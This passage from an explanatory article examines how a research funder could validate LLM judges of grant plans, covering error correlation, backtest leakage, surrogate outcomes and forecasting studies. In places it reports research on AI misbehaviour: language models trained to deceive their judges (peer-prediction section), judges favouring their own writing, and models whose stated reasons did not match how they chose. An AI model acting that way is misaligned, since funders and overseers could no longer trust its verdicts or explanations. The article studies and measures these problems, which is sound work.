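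On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But a funder without outcomes doesn't know which model is best. The average model was right on about 67.5% of pairs in the first dataset, so the panel did better there than a model picked at random would on average.

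Other studies found shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products.

| Panel | Number of judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
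| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel with more independent errors isn't necessarily more accurate. The majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for the ten open-model judges, counting ties as wrong. *SynthAVE*'s panel also beat each of its members, though it was worth only 2.6 independent judges.

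Using one model many times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang found that the errors of repeated samples from the same model correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Thorne and colleagues had one model play a council of five characters, and the council did no better than a single review.

Ignoring shared errors can also make weak evidence look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that counted each pair of answers only once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only under the first test.

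Measuring error correlation requires known right answers. The funder can get these by planting defects, but judges that make different mistakes about budgets could still make the same mistakes about which research fields will succeed.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

In the German medical study, most of the models that marked their own answers were more generous to them than other models were. Self-preference is harder to measure when a judge chooses between two answers, since a strong model may choose its own because it is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that didn't include its answers.

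Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But the paired answers may not have been exactly equal. When people sorted deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with about 80% of the models' decisions about which pairs were equal.

The funder could run a similar test by having the model it uses as a judge and another model each polish the same ten human-written plans. If the judge picks its own versions much more often than other judges pick those versions, the funder should use a different judge for plans written with that model.

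### Scoring judges by how well they predict one another

*Peer prediction* scores a judge by how much its report helps to predict other judges' reports. Researchers developed it to encourage online workers to answer honestly when nobody could check their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

A separate model, called the expert, first estimates the probability of judge B's answer, then estimates it again after reading judge A's. Judge A's score is

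$$\log \Pr(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{B's answer})$$

Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that B will call a budget too small. After reading A's answer, the expert raises the estimate to 80%, and B does call the budget too small. A scores log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. An uninformative answer that left the estimate at 50% would have scored 0, and a misleading one that lowered it to 20% would have scored about −0.92.

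The mathematical guarantee assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Under that assumption, no model can raise its score by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives higher scores than honesty. Qiu and colleagues proved that both results still hold approximately when beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough.

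Peer prediction was tested on questions from 85 fields. It recovered most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through training to deceive, even when the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew.

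But an honest answer can still be wrong. Suppose nine judges sincerely favour polished plans, and a tenth ignores polish and checks the budgets. The nine earn high scores because their verdicts help predict one another. The tenth may earn almost nothing, even if it is the only judge that can tell which plans will fail, because its verdicts may not help predict anyone else's. The funder could use peer prediction to look for careless or deceptive judges, but it shouldn't choose its best forecaster this way, because LLM judges share so many errors.

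The choice of scale also affects what we can learn from scores without knowing the right answers. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies how to rank systems that each produce many pieces of work. If a judge passes good work more often than bad, and makes mistakes at the same rate for every system, the system with the most passes is the best. With three or more score levels, even unlimited data may not settle the ranking. If one system gets only 2s and another gets equal numbers of 1s and 3s, which one is better depends on how good the work behind each score is. A funder comparing two groups of applicants could therefore use pass or fail, but it would first need to check that its judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both.

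## Building a test from past cases and early results

The funder can get some evidence about outcomes before its 100 plans finish. Its archive holds older plans that have succeeded or failed, and the current plans will produce early results within a year or two. The funder can also ask its judge and its reviewers related questions that already have answers.

### Running a backtest

In a backtest, the judge scores old plans without seeing how they turned out. The funder picks a cut-off date, say 1 March 2021, and collects the plans as applicants had submitted them by then. It removes anything that wasn't available on that date, such as award letters and final reports. Then it correlates the judge's scores with a measure of success defined beforehand.

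The funder should choose the judge's instructions using one group of plans and test them on another. If it tried 20 versions of the instructions on the same 85 plans, and they all produced scores unrelated to success and to each other, the best version's scores would still correlate with success at about 0.2 on average, by chance.

### When the model has already read the result

A model may have read about a plan's result during training, and telling it to ignore what it read doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models were more accurate on questions whose answers they had probably seen than on questions whose answers came later. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

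One comparison suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended a few months earlier, had 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 scored slightly better.

A model's reasoning often won't reveal the leak either. The three reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested almost never mentioned later facts when told not to, yet they had larger gaps than the other six. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that splits a model's reasons into separate claims, checks the date of each, and bases the prediction only on claims that pass. This should catch leaks that appear in the stated reasons, but it could miss a memory that only affects which claims the model makes.

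Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a judge look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge with no such memory would give a plan a 30% chance, and the plan succeeded. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the squared error falls by 75%, to 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this as a general rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, and add that leakage distorts scores most on outcomes that surprised people at the time.

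The usual check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie showed that this can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cut-off, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, because a model's information about the world is more current just after its training stops than a year later. Equal scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a test is free of memorised answers either.

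They propose two better comparisons. One looks for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cut-off, since accuracy based on general knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised results end abruptly. The other compares the judge with a similar model that can't have seen any of the results. To check these methods, they trained two copies of a model on nearly the same documents, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The methods detected this deliberate leak. In tests on real models, they found a jump at GPT-5.5's cut-off in December 2025. The comparison with a similar model found no significant leakage in five models, though it could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

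A simpler approach is to use only plans whose results became known after the model was released. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers publish training cut-off dates as a guide for users, and that models sometimes know about later events. The release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody has updated the model or its instructions since.

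A backtest on a long plan may also test too short a forecast. Suppose a plan began in March 2021, its results came out in June 2026, and the judge's training data ended in December 2025. That data can't include the results, but it may include the team's interim papers, and it does include evidence of which methods in the field worked out between 2021 and 2025. The backtest would then show how well the judge forecasts six months ahead, when the funder needs to know how well it forecasts five years ahead.

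A model trained only on text from before March 2021 would avoid this. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes such models with up to 4 billion parameters, which perform nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size. But these models are much weaker than the judge a funder would use, so a backtest on one of them is weak evidence of how well that judge would perform.

### Pages that changed after the date

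If the judge can search the web, the funder also has to keep later information out of the search results. Date filters don't do this reliably. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran Google searches for 393 forecasting questions, limited to pages dated before each question opened. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and revealed the answer for 41%. One of these pages was a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another was an article from 2016 with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

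They then took 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer. A model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as answering 50% every time. When it read the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11.

A funder's own records can leak later information too. A project's web page may list papers that came out later, and the archive may hold the plan as the team revised it after the award. Financial databases have the same fault. Paleka and colleagues note that many no longer show the earnings Enron originally reported for 1998 to 2001, because the company restated them in 2002. The funder should use the file as submitted and either turn off web search or let the judge search only copies of pages saved before the cut-off date. If the judge's accuracy then drops sharply, leakage was probably raising it.

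Filtering search results helps, but the few later facts that remain can affect many plans. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 filtered results still contained later facts. If a judge read 50 results per plan and these leaks were spread at random, it would see at least one leak for about half the plans.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) makes the same point about the models that match a query to documents, whose training must also have ended before the date in question in a backtest.

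### Which old plans have results

The archive has outcomes only for plans that somebody carried out. The funder can check how much this limits the backtest by having the judge choose 10 plans from an old round. If the funder rejected six of them at the time, the backtest covers only the other four.

The funder can trace rejected plans that found money elsewhere, though these are probably better than the other rejected plans. In future rounds, it could award a few grants by lottery among the plans that pass a check for fatal flaws, which would show how plans turn out across the whole range of scores. *HindSight* (2026) avoids relying on funding decisions by comparing research ideas with later papers, but an idea that matches no paper in its collection scores zero, even if that is because nobody has tried it.

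Choosing only plans with known results can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021 and scored in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be scored in 2025 only if the answer was no. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one benchmark had this kind of flaw. If a funder in 2026 tests its judge on ten-year plans from 2020 that already have a result, many of those plans will have failed early. The funder should include only plans old enough that any result, good or bad, would be known by now.

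### When acceptance helps a plan succeed

Dawes describes admissions officers who feel vindicated when a student they rated highly does well, although much of the credit belongs to the graduate programme. His other example is a waiter who expects some diners to tip badly, gives them less attention and gets a smaller tip.

An LLM judge that scores a 2021 plan today can't have influenced the plan's outcome, but the reviewers did, and the judge may share their tastes. Suppose half the funded plans received their full budget and 60% of them succeeded, while the other half had their budgets cut and 40% succeeded. Suppose also that the money explains the whole difference. A judge that could only guess which plans had pleased the reviewers enough to escape a cut would still have a validity of 0.2.

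If this is happening, the judge's validity will fall when the funder compares only plans with similar budgets. That comparison may also understate the judge's skill, because better plans may have received more money for good reasons. Awarding the money by lottery avoids this problem, because the scores then don't affect who gets it.

For the current round, the funder should keep the judge's scores from the people who run and support the projects. It should also store the scores, the instructions and the name of the model now. Dawes recommended that clinicians record their predictions in advance, because people tend to remember the cases they got right. With an LLM judge, a record dated before the outcomes exist also ensures that the model can't have seen them when it gave its scores.

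### When an early result can stand in for a late one

Proxy outcomes shorten the wait, but a proxy that correlates with the outcome can still lead to bad choices. Here are five invented plans, with each plan's citations after two years and the number of patients it had helped after ten years.

| Plan | Citations after 2 years | Patients helped after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 20 | 3,000 |
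| C | 30 | 4,000 |
| D | 40 | 8,000 |
| E | 50 | 5,000 |

The correlation is 0.79, which most funders would be very happy with. But someone who could extend only one project and went by citations would choose E over D, because citations don't reflect all of D's value. Perhaps E developed a method that other laboratories quickly adopted, while D built a patient registry that took years to become useful.

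The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that rules this out in 1989. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the treatment a person received, $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the early measure and $X$ is what was known about that person beforehand. The condition is that once you know $S$ and $X$, also knowing $W$ would not change your forecast of $Y$. Tumour size would fail as a stand-in for survival if a drug shrank tumours but also damaged the heart. In the table, citations fail because knowing that a plan built a registry would still change your forecast.

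A single measure will rarely meet this condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*, which is the late outcome one would predict from all the early measures:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

The method uses older cases, where both early and late results are available, to estimate how early results predict late ones. It then applies that estimate to new cases that have only early results. This also requires that the new cases allow a fair comparison, as when a lottery decides who gets the treatment, and that early results predict late ones in the same way in the old and new cases.

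Researchers tested the surrogate index on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicted later employment. Six quarters of data from Riverside gave an estimate close to the programme's real effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the full nine years of data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that the index can give more precise estimates than the real outcome because it leaves out later variation unrelated to the treatment. In that paper's own experiment, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those on actual revenue over 18 months, but choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

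Prentice's condition also matters for testing the judge itself. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.4 with early citations, and citations correlate at 0.5 with lasting value. As with expert ratings, these two figures barely limit the judge's correlation with lasting value, which could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99. It is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 only if the judge's scores provide no further information about lasting value once the citations are known.

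Online platforms have more experience with proxies than research funders do, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. At a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), experts from 15 platforms mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The main exceptions involved pricing, aggressive efforts to raise revenue, and quality. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

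A funder shouldn't rely too heavily on the 95%, since going from two weeks to two months is a much smaller step than going from two years to ten. The funder's proxies also measure quality, where reversals are more common. If it rewarded early citations, applicants could write quick, fashionable papers, and the link between citations and value might weaken.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a surrogate can also fail when something unmeasured affects both the early and the late results, even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. A talented team, for example, may get early citations and also do valuable work later, but raising another team's citations wouldn't give it the same talent.

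Early results are more trustworthy as evidence of failure than of success. If the kidney disease marker doesn't survive freezing, the funder knows within months that the plan can't work as written, but if it does survive, the plan has passed only one of several tests. A good set of proxies for the funder would therefore include the results of each plan's essential steps.

### Seed questions

The funder can also test its reviewers and its judge on seed questions, whose answers it already knows. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of using them, the *classical model*. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes and the spread of foodborne disease.

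Each expert gives a range for each of several quantities, such as how many patients a similar trial recruited in its first year. The method scores the expert on two things. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability of seeing misses at least as bad as the expert's if each range had its stated chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges will miss about once on average, and the chance of missing five or more times is about 0.2%. *Informativeness* is how narrow the ranges are, which matters because an expert can score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a million. The method multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a threshold.

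In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. But most of the studies had at least one expert who did well. Weighting experts by their performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the studies, while equal weights did best in three and averaging the experts' ranges did best in four.

That comparison favours the performance weights, because the same seeds set the weights and tested the result. When researchers set the weights with some seeds and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better than equal ones, though they were less accurate than in the first comparison. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from people who use the method.

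It is less clear whether skill on seed questions carries over to the real question. The answers to real questions rarely arrive during a study, so even the stricter tests compare performance on one set of seed questions with performance on another. An early study found that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions didn't predict how well they did in their own field, so such questions are no substitute for seed questions from that field. Tetlock and colleagues found that even within a field, specialists had an advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders. Similarly, a reviewer who knows how fast clinics recruit may not know whether a new marker will work.

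The funder should therefore write separate seeds for recruitment, costs and scientific results, and use each set only to weight opinions on that kind of question. For an LLM judge, the answers must also be newer than the model's training data, or the seeds will test its memory.

### Correcting the judge's average with a few outcomes

Sometimes outcomes exist but take a lot of work to find. Suppose the funder wants to know what share of all its projects succeed. It has 2,100 finished projects in its archive, but an investigator needs several days to work out whether each one succeeded, so it can investigate only 100.

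It could use only the 100 results, or it could let the judge estimate a chance of success for every project and average those. The first option wastes what the judge knows, and the second includes all of the judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them. Their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

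The first term is the judge's average over the $N$ projects nobody has investigated. The second is the judge's average overestimate on the $n$ projects with known results $Y_j$.

Suppose the judge's average is 45% on the 2,000 projects without results and 47% on the 100 with results, of which 30 succeeded. The judge was too optimistic by 17 points, so the corrected estimate is 45 − 17 = 28%. A 95% confidence interval is

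$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its forecasts. The width depends mostly on how good the judge is.

| Method | Correlation with success | Standard deviation of forecasts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outcomes alone | – | – | ±9.0 points |
| With a weak, cautious judge | 0.3 | 0.2 | ±8.7 points |
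| With a weak, overconfident judge | 0.3 | 0.4 | ±10.1 points |
| With a strong judge | 0.8 | 0.4 | ±5.7 points |

The overconfident judge makes the estimate worse than using no judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that fixes this by multiplying the judge's forecasts by a factor $\lambda$ in both terms. A well-chosen $\lambda$ is close to zero for a useless judge, so the funder relies mostly on the outcomes. But no choice of $\lambda$ makes a judge with a validity of 0.3 very helpful.

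The funder has to pick the 100 projects at random. If it investigated the famous ones, the judge's error on those might differ a lot from its error on the rest. For the same reason, it can't use results from funded plans to correct the judge's average for rejected ones. The correction doesn't change the ranking, because it takes the same 17 points off every project.

### When the labels are ratings

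The same arithmetic works if experts' ratings take the place of outcomes, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses it to work out how many ratings a study needs. Suppose 200 expert ratings would give the precision the funder wants. If the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.84), 65 ratings and 2,000 LLM scores do equally well. More LLM scores help less and less, and the number of ratings can never fall below

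$$n^*(1-\rho^2)$$

where $n^*$ is the number needed without the judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the ratings. Here that minimum is 60. The British grant reviewers' average scores correlated with a model's at only 0.26, and at that level the minimum is 187 out of 200, so the model would save almost nothing.

Expert ratings are most useful on items where the judge predicts them poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in expert ratings on one half of the items and 30% on the other. The cheapest design has experts rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second.

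But the method now estimates the average rating the experts would have given if they had rated everything. If they would call 60% of the projects promising and only 30% succeed, extra ratings will bring the estimate closer to 60% and narrow the interval around the wrong number. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and notes that the method doesn't deal with unreliable raters.

### How many finished plans the funder needs

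To find out whether the judge can predict success at all, the funder needs enough outcomes to tell its validity from zero. A standard approximation for the number of plans is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where $r$ is the true validity. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For a validity of 0.3, $\operatorname{artanh}(0.3) \approx 0.31$, and the answer is about 85 plans. A validity of 0.5 needs about 30, and 0.2 needs about 195.

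Even 85 plans give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.48. Comparing the plans in pairs wouldn't help much, because all 3,570 pairs would draw on the same 85 outcomes. Plans that depend on the same technology may also succeed or fail together, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent plans.

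The figure of 85 results holds only if the plans cover the full range of quality. Suppose the archive has results only for funded plans, the 10% that reviewers liked best, and that the judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with the reviewers' and both have a validity of 0.3 among all applicants. The judge's validity among the funded plans would then be only about 0.17, and the funder would need about 270 results to detect it, which would take 27 years at 10 grants a year.

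Showing that the judge is better than the reviewers is even harder. If the judge's validity is 0.3, the reviewers' is 0.2, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, the funder needs about 440 plans from the full range. Few funders have that many comparable results, so most would have to pool their archives and agree on what counts as success.

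## How LLM judgements have compared with real outcomes

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared judgements of plans and ideas with what later happened. Most of the quick outcomes come from machine learning, where a computer can carry out an idea and measure the result in hours or days. The slowest outcomes are patent citations to scientific papers, made years after the papers came out.

### Predicting one experiment

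*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started with average solutions to eight past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate prediction programs. Three language models proposed 288 changes to these solutions, wrote the code and ran it. Five models then read each proposal, its code and the current score, and predicted the new score. The table covers the 269 proposals with usable results and gives score changes in standard deviations, so that the eight contests are comparable.

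| Model | Correlation with actual change | Right about better or worse | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

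Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. But so does any imperfect forecaster, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will turn out exceptionally well. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the actual change is, on average, when the model predicts a change of 1. The last column gives this as $r^2/b$, where $r$ is the correlation and $b$ is the figure in the fourth column. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80, so its predictions were slightly too extreme, and shrinking them by about a fifth would correct for this.

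A correlation of 0.70 is higher than almost any figure for expert prediction in Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the task was easier because the ideas varied more than a normal batch would. Half of the time, Bansal and colleagues had the models propose changes meant to lower the score. More variation raises the correlation, as with Thorndike's pilots, and applications to a funder would probably vary less because the applicants are all trying to succeed. The contests were also public, so the models' training data may have included accounts of what worked in them.

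Accuracy also varied a lot between contests. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation in one and 2% in another. The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done better.

### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a separate benchmark from TASTE, tests whether models can choose a good series of experiments. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results before choosing the next one. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the benchmark's eight tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

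A model is twice as efficient as the best expert if it reaches a certain score in 20 hours and the expert needs 40. Of 20 models, Opus 5.5 was the most efficient, at 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This is the best result in favour of a model's research judgement, but the model didn't have to judge the whole plan in advance, because it could try something else when an experiment failed. Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation made an average error below about 0.21 impossible.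 The models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

Foresight has also improved more slowly. Prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, while the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Much of the progress in choosing experiments may therefore come from using feedback well, but a model judging plans for a funder gets no feedback before ranking them.

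The tasks also came with a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the scores as they worked, and might also have done worse without them.

Jaffe and Sherburn read the records of the attempts and found that the models were still behind experts in one skill, accounting for random variation in scores. The best experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress.

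### Picking the better of two ideas

Research ideas are more like a funder's plans than single changes to a program are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, and counted the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than its training data. It picked the better method in 77% of pairs, compared with about 52% before training.

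For 45 pairs about language models, they also asked 25 experts, five for each topic. The trained system was right on 29 pairs (64%). The experts' majority vote was right on 22 (49%), no better than a coin flip. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises that to 27 (60%). The seven-pair gap between the system and the majority vote could be due to chance.

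The experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, and Wen and colleagues note that reviewers at a large AI conference agree about as often. The 75% figure overstates how much the experts had in common, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The experts had little shared opinion for an LLM judge to learn, and what they shared didn't help them predict outcomes.

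The scoring rule may make the untrained models look worse than they were. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 30% of pairs, for example, its 52% score would mean it was right on 74% of the others. The experts saw each pair only once, so they didn't face this penalty.

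Papers usually report that their own new method won, so a model could also do well by spotting the new method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won. They also tested for hundreds of other shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as favouring more specialised ideas. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% where it pointed to the loser. It seems to have relied on such features a little, but most of its accuracy doesn't depend on any one of them.

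The test most like a funder's problem used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, and the system predicted whether each idea would beat an established method. It was right on 21 of 33 (64%). With so few ideas, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 47% to 78%. Always predicting the same side might also have done well, if one side won most of the time.

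In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which is cheap to run. They made 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards that rank methods by benchmark score. The table gives accuracy under the same strict rule about order.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, best trained version | GPT-5, untrained |
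|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs from language research | 25% | 77% | 61% |
| 705 pairs from other fields, 2024 or later | 13% | 49% | 46% |
| Wen and colleagues' pairs | 20% | 67% | not given |

The first row overstates how well the trained model would do on new plans. The test ideas were different from the training ideas, but they often came from the same leaderboards and years, so the model could learn which kinds of method do well on a particular benchmark. The second row is a better guide, and it shows almost no lead over GPT-5. If the model's answers were stable as often in the second test as in the first (over 85% of the time), it was right on at most about 58% of the pairs where its answer was stable.

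Leaderboards also mix methods from different years, and newer methods tend to win. All but one of the trained versions strongly preferred newer ideas on the easiest pairs. That preference would not help a funder choose among 100 plans submitted in the same month, though it may predict leaderboard results well.

Asking the trained models for reasons didn't reliably reveal how they chose. One version stopped giving reasons during training but kept predicting well. Another gave reasons such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

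### Which ventures raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ruled out memorised answers by asking models for predictions before the outcomes existed. They used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, to produce a ranking. When the campaigns closed, the researchers compared the rankings with the amount each project had raised.

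The same comparisons were given to 346 managers with experience of evaluating business options, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision. Correlations between the humans' rankings and the outcomes ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Combining models, or combining people with models, didn't beat the best model alone.

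The correlation of 0.74 is based on 30 projects, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.87. It is also slightly inflated because it comes from the best of many models, picked after the results were known. Still, several models did well without any training on past Kickstarter results.

This may not be foresight about strategy. People fund a Kickstarter project because they like the pitch, so the outcome largely measures how persuasive the pitch is. A language model trained on millions of reactions to products may be very good at predicting this even if it can't predict whether the company can build the product. The amounts raised also differed by orders of magnitude, which makes these projects easier to rank than 100 plans of similar quality.

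Some researchers have tried to predict how start-ups will fare. *PHBench* (2026) uses data from product launches to predict which companies will raise a Series A, an early round of venture capital, within 18 months. The language models were given only anonymised numbers, so it tests how well they handle statistics, not how well they judge a business plan. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025) describes a design closer to the one Dawes recommends, in which a language model turns founders' profiles into cues and other models trained on outcomes combine them. It counts 922 of its 10,825 founders as successes because their companies raised, sold for or were valued at more than $500 million. The companies of founders it counts as failures all raised between $100,000 and $4 million. Because it leaves out everyone in between, successes and failures are easier to tell apart than they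 would be among a funder's applicants.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The humans in these comparisons did badly, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) suggests that reviewers of research proposals do too. The study used ideas about how to prompt language models, some written by human experts and the others by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within their preferred topics. The researchers had three months to carry it out and write a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether a human or the system had written the original idea.

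| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

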